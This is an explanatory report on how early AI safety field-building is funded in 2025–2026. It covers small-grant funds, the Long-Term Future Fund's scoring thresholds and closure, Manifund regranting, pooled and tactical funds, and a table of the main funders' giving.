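# How early AI safety field-building is funded: small-grant funds, public boards, tactical funds and foundations

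## What field-building funding is and where it comes from

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, through technical research and policy work. Field-building is the part of that effort that supplies people, skills, organisations and meeting places, rather than doing the research itself. Little of it earns revenue, so people who start field-building projects usually rely on grants, which are sums of money a funder gives for a stated purpose without expecting repayment or ownership.

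AI safety employed a few dozen people full time in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding*, which credits much of the growth to deliberate recruiting and training. Philanthropists had already tried to grow other young fields with such methods, including bioethics, geriatrics and the American conservative legal movement. Muehlhauser (2017) reviewed these efforts in *New Report on Early Field Growth* and concluded that the obvious methods (workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres) often work.

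The simplest form of field-building is a course. BlueDot Impact, a training charity, teaches the basics of AI safety online and has reached more than 7,000 people, according to 80,000 Hours. Fellowships take fewer people and give each of them more support. MATS, which began as a part-time project run by Stanford students, runs a research programme in Berkeley where experienced mentors guide early-career researchers. Founding an institute costs even more. Coefficient Giving, the foundation that gives the most to AI safety, described one such grant in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It gave an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its staff approved the money 12 days after the first conversation.

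The boundary between field-building and research is unclear. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, set one in a request for proposals, a funder's public call for applications on a stated theme. A university lab could get money through it for a training programme or a workshop, but was unlikely to get general funding for its research.

### From a first $25,000 to a multi-million renewal

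Suppose two engineers in Warsaw want to run an evening course on AI safety for people who work in computer security. They need $25,000 to teach thirty students once, which covers a room, materials and part-time pay. They have no legal entity and no track record.

A large foundation is a poor place to start for people seeking small grants. Longview Philanthropy, which advises very rich donors, rarely considers grants below $200,000, according to Manifund, a platform where projects post public requests for money. Staff time is probably much of the reason. Coefficient Giving, a large foundation, told applicants in its recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker would likely direct more than $30 million in the first year. That is about $600,000 per working week, so a grantmaker who spent a week on a $25,000 request would have less time for much larger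 ones.

Small-grant funds are meant to fill this gap. They take open applications and mostly make grants below about $200,000. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes two that would suit the engineers. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the older Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 and says it responds in six to eight weeks. BlueDot, which teaches and now also makes grants, offers Seed Grants of $20,000 to $200,000 and takes about four weeks to decide.

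The engineers might also get money through regranting, in which a donor gives a budget to a regrantor, who chooses the recipients. On Manifund, the regrantor usually starts with a conversation, then writes a public explanation of the grant. Staff check that the grant is legal, legitimate and within the charity's mission, then release the money to the recipient's account. Manifund expected most regrants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation.

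The pilot goes well, and the engineers now want $150,000 for a year's work and a first full-time salary. A small-grant fund can still cover that. If a university offers them free classrooms for the summer, provided they sign by the end of the month, they might instead turn to a tactical fund, which makes quick grants for time-limited opportunities. The main example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, has no open application, so its manager would have to hear of them. It is also a pooled fund, in which one manager spends money on behalf of several donors.

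Once the project has grown to around $500,000, with four staff and courses in three cities, it can apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the investor Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz give money on the advice of several evaluators. In its main 2026 round, the fund recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, an average of about $550,000. The engineers would have to wait months for a result, since applications closed on 22 April and the fund published its recommendations on 30 September. By this stage they could also apply to Coefficient Giving, which sorts its money for founders into pre-seed grants of $200,000 to $2 million, seed grants of $2 million to $20 million, and larger sums for organisations that can scale. A team can ask for its next grant before the current one runs out.

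Two years on, the engineers ask for a renewal of $4 million. That is as much as the Transformative AI Fund expects to give in all of 2026, and eight times the largest grant on Manifund. Only a foundation or a very large pooled fund can make a grant that large. The type of grant has probably changed too. Their first $25,000 paid for one course, but the renewal may come as general support, which Georgetown Law defines as a grant for an organisation's overall work instead of a specific project. BlueDot received such a grant from Coefficient Giving in 2025, worth $25.6 million over three years.

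Some organisations have moved from small early grants to much larger ones. Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks develop during training, got its first $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors in August 2023 and $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund later that year, according to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026). Coefficient Giving gave it another $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that then received $160 million. Manifund tells this story to raise money for regranting and chose its best case. The order of funders also varies. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, got $335,000 from regrantors only after it had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Manifund's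 *Regranting in 2026* (2026).

How much credit the first funder deserves in such a case depends on the grant's counterfactual impact. Impact Frontiers, which writes guidance for investors, describes this as the difference between the outcome people experienced and the outcome they would likely have experienced otherwise, and warns that the question is hard to answer definitively. For a field-building grant, the question of what would have happened otherwise comes up twice.

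One question about a grant is whether the project would have found the money elsewhere. Jesse Hoogland, the founder of Timaeus, said that early regrants let the group start months sooner, not that it would never have existed without them. Another question is what the project itself changed. Nearly 1,000 of the people BlueDot has reached now work full time in AI safety, but many would have done so anyway. 80,000 Hours therefore assumes that the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to join the field, and estimates the effect as equivalent to nearly 100 careers. That estimate is proportional to the assumed percentage.

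### Independence and scale

A grantee is independent when it can work without bending to one donor's wishes, it does not rely on money from companies it studies or wants regulated, and opponents cannot easily use its funding to discredit it. The last condition matters most in policy. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that money is less interchangeable in policy than in service delivery, because a policy group's funding sources affect its standing. A right-of-centre group benefits from visibly right-of-centre funders, and a group working on European policy benefits from European funders. Coefficient Giving also acknowledges that Good Ventures, which is Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's charity and its own largest funder, declines some good opportunities, such as funding certain conservative groups.

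Many of the foundation's main grantees want Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their budgets. For example, a group that accepts at most half its money from one donor and has raised $300,000 elsewhere can take no more than $300,000 from Good Ventures. Each additional dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept about one more from Good Ventures.

Pooled funds differ on whether to accept money from AI companies. The Astralis Foundation, a British non-profit with a Swedish sister foundation, pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant. It refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. The British government's AI Security Institute lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the backers of its Alignment Project, a £27 million research programme, alongside public bodies and philanthropies.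 Having many donors protects the project's grantees from any one of them, but some of those donors build the systems that the grantees study.

A funder's scale can mean the total amount of money it gives or the largest single project it can fund, and a funder can rank high on one measure but not the other. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, averaging about $7,200 each and totalling $9.15 million. Resolution's one grant is more than 17 times that total and two and a half times the entire 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

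Grants of that size tend to make an organization less independent, at least at first. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is the sole funder to start, but Resolution says it aims to raise money from a mixture of sources later. FAR.AI, which does both research and field-building, has raised a smaller sum from more funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the supporters.

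Donors' wealth limits the scale of funding, and so does the field's absorptive capacity, which is the amount of money it can put to good use given its organisations, founders and managers. EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund, argues that the main shortage is now of organisations. In its view, the field has plenty of support for training individuals but much less for starting new organisations, and new wealth from AI companies may soon widen the gap.

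### The main funders and the growth of the total

The figures below come from Manifund's bulletin as of 1 November 2026. They cover all giving to AI safety, including research and policy, because most funders do not report field-building separately. "Staff" means the number of full-time equivalent staff working on AI safety.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 giving | Expected 2026 giving | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
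| Coefficient Giving | Foundation, mainly funded by Moskovitz and Tuna | $409M | $1B | 75 (estimate) |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M (estimate) | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with its own funds | $60M | $200M (target) | 18 (estimate) |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | $30M | $100M (upper limit) | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund, UK and Sweden | not given | $100M (target) | 12 |
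| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Evaluator-led rounds for Tallinn and Moskovitz | $35M | $64M | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | New evaluator-led rounds for several donors | $0 | $45M (expected first round) | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Tactical, pooled fund | about $15M (estimate) | $40M (private communication) | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M (estimate) | 2 (estimate) |
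| BlueDot Impact | Training charity that makes small grants | $0 (under $10,000) | $11M (extrapolated) | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin fund of the investor Jan Beckers | not given | about $10M (estimate) | 2 |
| Manifund | Public board and regranting platform | $6M | $8M (extrapolated) | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Small-grant fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M (estimate) | 1 |

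The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with Coefficient Giving supplying more than half in both years. The 2026 total is much less certain. The OpenAI Foundation, Longview and Astralis account for about $550 million of it. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grantees by November, Longview's target comes from a hiring page it has since taken down, and the Astralis figure comes from a job advertisement.

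Some money is also counted twice. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, the tactical fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, passed most of its remaining money to applicants through Lightcone Commons. Manifund judges that this overlap does not change the overall picture, and the traceable cases support this. Even if every dollar BlueDot gives away came from Coefficient Giving, these three flows would add up to about $17 million, or 1% of the 2026 total.

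The staff column also leaves out people who choose grants part time. Lightcone Commons has two staff but fifteen confirmed evaluators, and thirteen regrantors gave away Manifund's regranting money in 2025.

Totals for earlier years are even rougher. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that all spending on AI safety in 2017 was about $9 million. For 2024, Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion a year, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security. The bulletin's total for 2025 falls within that range, so the two estimates don't show how much giving grew from 2024 to 2025.

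A single funder's own series is better evidence. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it was on track to pass $1 billion for the year. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. (Manifund's higher figure for 2025, $409 million, adds up two of the foundation's public grant lists, one of which covers other catastrophic risks as well.)

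Funding for small grants has grown too, but from a low base. The Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund together gave about $7 million in 2025. The comparable sum for 2026, including BlueDot's new grants, is about $23 million. In both years that is roughly one dollar in eighty of the total. Larger funders also make some small grants (Coefficient Giving's start at $12,000), so the true share is higher. But the open-application funds where a team like the Warsaw engineers would begin still handle a very small part of the money.

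## The Long-Term Future Fund: small grants from part-time experts

For most of its life, the Long-Term Future Fund was an obvious place to ask for a first, small grant in AI safety. Anyone could apply with almost any project meant to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and the people who chose which applications to fund worked mainly in other jobs. EA Funds, the platform that ran the fund, counts more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and August 2026, when the fund closed. The average grant was about $43,000.

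Much of the fund's contribution to the field came from supporting individuals. Many of its grants covered one person's living costs for some months while they learned the subject, tested a research idea or switched from another career.

### One manager, then a committee

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) created EA Funds in 2017. CEA supports effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out how money and time can do the most good. CEA's *Introducing the EA Funds* proposed that donors would choose among four funds and a specialist would choose the recipients.

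Nick Beckstead, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy and a trustee of CEA, ran the long-term fund alone. He meant to use it for grants he wanted to make but could not make through Open Philanthropy. He found fewer of these than he expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's spending on the same causes was growing fast, and he judged that extra hours would do more good in his main job. He stepped down in the summer of 2018. CEA (2018) published his reasons and admitted that it had moved its staff to other projects earlier that year.

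In October 2018 CEA handed the fund to a committee of five, which would make grants three times a year. CEA expected a team to spend more time on each decision and to hear of projects through more people's networks. One reader asked what qualified the members to judge research, since none of them seemed to have a record as a researcher. Matt Fallshaw, the committee's chair, answered that he had followed the field for over ten years and that the members would consult outside experts when they lacked the knowledge themselves. The reader still had doubts, arguing that nobody would fund vaccine research just because they liked its aims and trusted the team, and that they would have experts assess every proposal.

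The committee later recruited working researchers but could not keep them. Adam Gleave and Evan Hubinger, both technical AI safety researchers, joined and left within about two years. Bergal (2023) explained in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that managers usually left to focus on their other work, and that technical researchers were especially hard to hire for the same reason.

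Asya Bergal became chair in February 2021 and let people apply at any time instead of in rounds. In each earlier round, the fund had received about 50 applications and granted about $450,000. Under Bergal, EA Funds offered to consider requests for anything from $1,000 to $500,000. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. The ratio of grants to applications rose from 16% to 30%.

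Bergal also stopped requiring a public report on every grant. She thought this brought in good applicants who would otherwise not have applied, and she accepted that outsiders would learn less about the fund's decisions. According to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 52 grantees with grants totaling $1.41 million asked not to be included in public reports in the sixteen months to April 2023.

### How the managers decided

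In the fund's early rounds, committee members voted separately and then discussed the applications until they agreed. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) attributed its April 2019 grants to both the votes and the discussion. As the number of applications grew, the managers came to rely on scores.

The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, a spin-off that the Long-Term Future Fund announced in 2023, publishes a rule of this kind in *Our grantmaking process*. One manager, called the principal investigator, studies the application, writes an assessment and scores the application from −5 to +5. Other managers read the application and assessment and may add their own scores. The ARM Fund approves the grant if the average score exceeds a threshold, which it expects to set between 2.5 and 3. Reviewers then check matters outside the managers' expertise, mainly charity law, and almost every approved grant passes.

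The parent fund used essentially the same rule, as the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* confirmed in August 2023. Its threshold changed with its finances. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, leaving less money in the field and bringing the fund more applicants. The managers then raised it to 2.5, and to 2.9 in the summer of 2023.

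Managers had already rejected some applications after a first look. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications between January 2022 and April 2023, and 50% of those that passed this screening, which implies that the screening removed about a quarter of applications.

Suppose the two engineers in Warsaw ask for $25,000 to run their evening course. The principal investigator likes the plan and gives it +4. A second manager gives it +3. A third doubts that the students will change careers and gives it +1. (These scores are invented.) The average is

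(4 + 3 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2.67.

The engineers would have received their grant in early 2023, when the threshold was 2.5, but not that August, when it was 2.9, even though the course had not changed.

The result also depends on which managers find time to vote. If the third manager doesn't vote, the average is 3.5 and the course passes at either threshold. Averaging also favours projects that everyone mildly likes. Three scores of +3 pass a threshold of 2.9, but one +5 and two +1s average 2.33 and fail. This can work against the ARM Fund's stated wish to back projects that will probably fail but could achieve a great deal, since such projects tend to divide opinion. Managers who felt unsure could reduce the problem by not voting.

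Bergal, the fund's chair, wrote in 2023 that by default only one manager looked at most applications, and that she often gave the second opinion herself. In many cases, then, there were few opinions to average.

The scores were also less exact than the decimals suggest. Managers mainly tried to judge whether a grant would reach the threshold, and did not score carefully when the answer was obvious. The difference between 2.4 and 2.6 was therefore more informative than the difference between 4 and 5.

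### What fell on each side of the line

In 2023, Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh, two of the managers, tried to show donors what the threshold meant for actual projects. Parikh ranked six months of applications by average score and added up their costs, starting from the top, to find the threshold for each possible budget. They then drew applications at random from each band, and Zhang blended them into fictional but representative grants. The table gives one from each band.

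| Budget for six months | Matching threshold | A fictional grant this budget would add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | not given | A year's stipend for a computer science PhD graduate to look for new ways that leading models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | Four months' stipend for a physics PhD student moving into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | A Spanish translation of a blog series on why this century may be the most important ($15,000) |
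| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year's grant for a PhD graduate whose earlier funding had produced no substantial results ($85,000) |
| $10 million | lower than the fund had ever used | Travel for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think especially important ($2,000) |

With the threshold at 2.9, the physics student would have received a grant, and some of the projects in the $5 million band would have missed out. Zhang also described a common borderline applicant, a recent graduate of a leading university who wants a stipend for independent research, shows some commitment to the field, and has a proposal that the managers find unconvincing. The median application of this kind would have passed at 2.0 and narrowly failed at 2.5, so whether someone starting out received a grant could depend as much on the fund's income as on their own merits.

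The Long-Term Future Fund later published two lists of projects close to its threshold for funding. In November 2023 it listed some of the most promising projects it had recently turned down, including a $25,000 request to continue research on a language model that plays chess. A year later it described nine fictionalised projects that it had narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected. They ranged from $6,000 for an engineer's weekend research to $175,000 for three years of a doctorate, and included $25,000 for a lawyer to finish a book on governing AI.

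Only one of the nine applications was plainly for field-building. An organisation in Southeast Asia that had already grown from 20 members to more than 250 wanted $50,000 for a year of workshops, local events and online outreach. The fund did not reveal which of the nine it had accepted, and a reader complained about this in the comments. Even so, the example suggests that a growing group with a track record could not be sure of getting a modest grant.

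### Judgement, delay and dependence

The case for part-time experts is that people who work in a field can recognise a good project before others do. The managers' favourite example is Robert Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI risk. According to the ARM Fund, its team was the first to fund his videos, when other funders doubted the value of technical communication outside academic papers and dense blog posts. The managers made the grant partly to learn whether such videos would work, and they count it among their best.

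Bergal's list of great grants includes AXRP, a podcast of research interviews, and SERI MATS, the training programme now called MATS. The MATS grant is the most relevant to field-building, since MATS has trained many other people. But the managers picked these successes themselves, in hindsight, from several hundred grants. The list shows that the fund sometimes backed strong projects early, but not whether the managers chose better than full-time staff would have from the same applications.

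Fund managers generally worked three to ten hours a week. At that rate, six managers would have had between one and three and a half hours, including paperwork, for each of the 878 applications that arrived in the year to March 2023. These short hours kept running costs low. In comments on a 2023 update, EA Funds put its operating costs for the previous year at about $700,000, less than 4% of what its two busiest funds gave away.

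Because the Long-Term Future Fund relied on part-time experts, some applicants waited a long time for a decision. Between January 2022 and April 2023, half of applicants had an answer within 29 days, but the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, so a minority must have waited far longer. One applicant wrote publicly that they had applied at the end of April and emailed twice over four months without a reply. The fund apologised and admitted that it had missed the emails. A wait like that can end a project at this stage, because an engineer with a job offer will probably take it and a free classroom will go to someone else.

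Bergal blamed the fund's structure as well as herself. The fund managers had no one managing them, so their hours were unpredictable. When applications came in fixed rounds, managers could set aside two weeks for them, but rolling applications needed continuous attention. Bergal assigned the applications, chased deadlines and checked the work of newer colleagues, which took longer the newer they were. Because managers often left, more and more of the fund's work passed through her, and she also had a job at Open Philanthropy. The managers also talked to each other less, and Bergal thought the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

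A former manager replied that the fund should hire people with more time and less expertise. The existing managers had considerable power but little training or support, and the former manager had grown sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. Managers who know a field usually know the applicants too, and a manager with two hours to spare will rely heavily on the opinion of someone they already trust. That can bring a good project to a funder's attention quickly, but it puts applicants whom nobody on the committee has met, such as two engineers in Warsaw, at a disadvantage.

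The fund was only partly independent of the largest donor, Open Philanthropy, which had historically provided about 40% of its money. EA Funds also disclosed in 2023 that Bergal's supervisor at Open Philanthropy sat on the board of the charity that housed the fund and regularly advised the head of EA Funds. The fund then tried to distance itself from Open Philanthropy. As a stopgap, Open Philanthropy agreed to stop giving directly and instead add two dollars for each dollar the fund raised elsewhere. Other donors' gifts then determined how much Open Philanthropy gave, but it still provided two-thirds of the combined money.

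### Why the managers closed it

Manifund puts the fund's giving at roughly $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024. The public database lists 20 grants totaling $1.2 million for 2025. For 2026, Manifund found $0.69 million in the database and $1.52 million on EA Funds' own chart. The recent figures are therefore uncertain, but giving clearly fell sharply.

An administrative change explains a little of the fall. EA Funds had been a project of Effective Ventures, a charity that took legal responsibility for several organisations. It left and merged into CEA on 1 July 2025, and announced a pause in processing new grants that June and July. But two months without new grants cannot account for a fall of almost 80%. A shortage of money doesn't seem to explain it either, because the fund still held about $3.7 million when it closed, three times what it had recorded in grants for 2025. In 2023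 the managers had more good applications than they could fund, but by the end they probably lacked the time or inclination to spend the money they had.

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund in its last years, gave reasons for stepping back, while noting that other managers might disagree with parts of them. By then, other funders had set up large programmes for research, career changes and field-building, so the fund was no longer almost the only source of such support. Parikh also thought the field most lacked the ability to notice and act on important ideas that others had missed, and doubted that more hours of evaluation were its greatest need. In Parikh's view, full-time grantmakers struggle to develop this ability because they spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, and their existing commitments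 make it hard to change direction.

That was always the argument for relying on people with other jobs. But Parikh also concedes that small grants, the fund's speciality, benefit greatly from staff with dedicated time for them. The objection to full-time grantmaking is therefore much stronger for large, risky grants for unfashionable ideas than for a $25,000 grant for an evening course.

The managers also believed that they had more valuable things to do. Oliver Habryka, who had joined the committee in 2018, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors share evaluators. Beckstead had left eight years earlier for much the same reason. Such departures are likely when a fund wants managers who have other important work.

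The remaining reason was legal. The fund was not a legal entity, so CEA was responsible for its grants. A charity must be able to show that its money served charitable purposes, which is easier when the recipient is another charity than when it is a person or a company. Charity law also restricts political work. Many of the grants that most excited Parikh were to individuals or for-profit companies, or for work close to policy and advocacy. Some also threatened CEA's reputation. These grants took up a disproportionate share of time, and Parikh began to limit what the fund would consider to grants CEA could comfortably handle.

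A count of rejected grants would not show this last effect. Legal reviewers may approve nearly everything they receive, as the ARM Fund says its own do, because managers have learned not to send them difficult cases. The evidence is one manager's recollection, so how much the fund lost this way is unknown. Parikh called CEA's caution reasonable but did not want to keep working within it. A fund can be independent of its donors and still be constrained by its host charity, so a policy group could persuade every fund manager and still be too awkward for the charity to fund.

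The managers decided to spend about $2.8 million of the remaining balance themselves, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. *The commons without the tragedy*, published by Lightcone Commons, now lists that round as decided. One of the managers had founded the platform, which created an obvious conflict of interest. Lightcone waived its fees, which normally add 5% to each grant. A reader replied that the fees were a smaller problem than personal ties, because the field is so small that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

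### The Transformative AI Fund

The other $0.9 million or so went to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. It also takes applications from anyone at any time, but EA Funds has staffed it in the way that Parikh thought unsuited to deep judgement. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs it full time. EA Funds planned to hire a second full-time officer who would spend more than 80% of their time on grants. Parikh stayed on as an adviser.

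EA Funds' precedent is its Animal Welfare Fund, which raised far more money after Karolina Sarek became its full-time head and hired a team. EA Funds regards that change as the main reason for the fund's success. This is encouraging evidence about fundraising and management, but weaker evidence about choosing AI safety projects, where the managers of the old fund thought close contact with the research mattered most.

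The Long-Term Future Fund's successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, expects to make few grants above $300,000, and its launch announcement rules out grants above about $1 million for the foreseeable future. It mainly funds technical safety and AI governance, along with field-building that supports them. It no longer funds work on biosecurity or nuclear risk except where they involve AI.

EA Funds defends open applications by arguing that they turn up projects nobody would have thought to ask for. It also thinks that reliable early money changes who tries to start something. Someone considering leaving a secure job faces months of uncertain fundraising, and a quick $25,000 grant shortens that period. EA Funds accepts that most such grants will achieve little, but hopes that a few large successes will justify the rest.

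The fund's stated response time is six to eight weeks, longer than its predecessor's median of 29 days at its busiest, and the fund warns of further delays on its application form. The comparison is a little unfair, because a published target allows for hard cases and EA Funds had said that the first months would be slow. Still, having a full-time head does not guarantee faster answers. The fund also depends on one person at least as much as the old one did on Bergal, although that person now works on it full-time.

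Its seed money would pay for only about twenty grants at the old fund's average size, so Lundin has to raise more while building the team and reading applications.

The charity still carries the same legal risk, because the new fund belongs to it and also plans to fund individuals and policy-adjacent work. Parikh, by contrast, described the friction as a matter of personal preference that the new fund would not inherit. CEA may get better at handling the risk. EA Funds and CEA say they are improving their procedures, and EA Funds was hiring someone to run operations across all its funds.

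The successor's biggest promises are about publication. The old fund's last narrative report covered grants up to March 2024, and after that the public had only a database. The Transformative AI Fund intends to report every quarter, with totals by subject and size that include private grants, some assessment of impact, and explanations of representative grants. The first report is due before the end of 2026. As of 1 November, the fund had published no report and the database listed none of its grants, though the database also had no third-quarter entries for any of EA Funds' other funds. The report does not seem to have appeared by early December.

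Donors therefore have little to go on except the people involved. The old managers retired the name partly because they thought the fund's record reflected the judgement of particular individuals and that a new team should earn its own. Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, takes the same view in *Transformative AI Fund*. It relied on the old fund for its recommendations in 2023 but does not extend that conclusion to the new one. It considers the seed grant a good sign, since the managers could have spent the money themselves. The sign would be stronger if the old fund's lead had not become an adviser to the new one. Giving What We Can expects to evaluate the fund once there are grants to examine, most likely in early 2027.

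## Public boards: Manifund, grantmaking.ai and opportunity listings

People who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund wrote to a committee in private, and outsiders usually heard of a project only after it had won a grant. Opportunity boards make more of this process public. Some list open grants and jobs for applicants. Others show donors projects that need money, so anyone can read a team's request before a donor has agreed to fund it.

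### Listings for applicants

The Effective Altruism *Opportunities Board* mainly lists jobs, courses, fellowships and volunteer posts. Each entry gives the organisation, place, cause and deadline, with a short AI-written description and a form for reporting mistakes. In August 2026 ERA, which runs research and training on AI risk, was using it to look for its first board members. The site lists few grants, though the two engineers in Warsaw might find a colleague there.

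AISafety.com, a website for people entering the field, listed 61 funders on its page *Funding* (2026) in March 2026, and 26 of them were accepting applications. Seven of those 26 were wholly or partly venture capital investors, which mostly want companies that can grow and repay them, so an evening course would have had fewer than twenty funders to try. Applicants also can't tell much about their chances from an "open" label. The page listed Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, as open at any time, but according to Manifund, it finds most of its grantees itself and doesn't answer most proposals.

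Neither page lists a funder or a budget. Listings are probably cheap to run, since nobody has to judge projects, but somebody has to keep checking them. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund was listed as open in March and had closed by the end of August.

Boards that serve donors have tended not to last. Of the four entries that AISafety.com classed as platforms, only Manifund was still open. GiveWiki, which had offered a single place to apply for AI safety money, was inactive. The Nonlinear Network, which showed applications to a group of donors, had held its last round in 2024. Superlinear, a site for prizes, was closed.

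### From a public proposal to a payment

Austin Chen, previously at the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, founded Manifund in 2023. Anyone can post a project there or donate to one, but much of the money for AI safety comes from regrantors, who distribute budgets given to them by other donors.

The Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship, a scheme to get more people writing about advanced AI, raised its money this way in June 2025. Its organisers posted a public proposal, and Neel Nanda, a regrantor who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, offered $60,000. He said publicly that existing funders had missed a good opportunity. Chen added $10,000. According to Manifund, regrantors decide on grants alone and are accountable for their quality, so Nanda did not need anyone else's vote.

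A regrantor's offer stays pending until Manifund's staff have finished their checks and released the money, and until then the regrantor cannot promise that money to anyone else. In 2025, for example, the public account of Leech, a regrantor and co-founder of the consultancy Arb Research, held $89,500, of which $4,500 was in pending offers and $85,000 was free to give. Regrantors cannot withdraw their budgets for themselves.

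Regrantors can also start the process themselves. Nanda asked Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, to apply, then gave it $200,000. In 2023 Joel Becker met Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness who was unsure whether he should even ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time, according to Manifund. Someone that hesitant would probably never have applied to a grant committee.

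*Where regrantors give*, Manifund's public record of its regranting programme, lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million, made by 22 regrantors to 201 projects by mid-2026. The average grant was therefore about $15,400, and the average project received about $25,400. In the cycle that began in April 2025, regrantors made 146 grants worth $2.0 million. Half were for about $6,500 or less, and many paid for a flight to a conference or a few weeks of work. Ten grants of $50,000 or more accounted for over 40% of the money.

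A $25,000 grant for a new course would thus be large for one regrantor but ordinary for two or three together. In June 2025, when Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, was about to run out of money, four regrantors gave it a total of $115,000 and other donors on the site added about $20,000. Apart was one of the eight projects that received the most from regrantors in that cycle. Together the eight raised about $1.24 million, only about a tenth of it from other donors. Those donors gave about $103,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, and almost nothing to the remaining six. Choosing projects by how much regrantors gave them will understate the role of other donors, but the figures do suggest that a proposal on the board usually still needs a regrantor to notice it.

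Manifund defends part-time regrantors by arguing that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. A person with specialist contacts may know two or three excellent projects that a foundation has missed. This argument is weaker for larger budgets, because the regrantor must look beyond the projects they already know. Manifund's plans therefore rely partly on adding people. With $5 million, it would start by giving 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 newer ones $50,000 each. The remaining $1 million could fund top-ups.

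Manifund asks donors to the programme to contribute 5% towards running costs, or $100,000 on a $2 million budget. That is unlikely to cover the equivalent of two full-time staff plus legal and payment work, so Manifund probably needs other income.

Funds can use Manifund too. In the first ten months of 2026, the tactical fund granted $2.77 million through it, out of $7.05 million that went through the whole site to about 167 projects. The Falcon Fund, which opened in April 2026, is smaller. Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and poker player who is also a regrantor, runs it with $500,000 and aims to decide within about a week. Most of its grants are meant to be between $25,000 and $150,000, so the money would cover at most twenty of them. By late September he had given $140,000 to five projects and renewed the call for proposals. On 1 November the fund's page showed 17 proposals. The engineers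 could have applied to it for money for their pilot or their first full year.

### The grantmaking.ai round

On Manifund, a project's page is mainly a request for money. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, Brooks (2026), a software founder who leads the engineering of grantmaking.ai, proposed a broader public profile for every organisation, project and independent researcher in the field. Each profile would show how much money they needed, how long their current funds would last and what experienced reviewers thought of them. A new donor with $500,000 could then find perhaps fifteen projects that several trusted people admired and that still needed money. Brooks argued that each donor now has to gather this information alone from private emails and conversations.

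Anton Makiievskyi, an individual donor, pays for both the platform and its first grant round. The organisers have published the size of the round but not the cost of the platform. Brooks built the platform with the designer Melissa Samworth, and Chen advises them. Manifund houses the project and handles payments.

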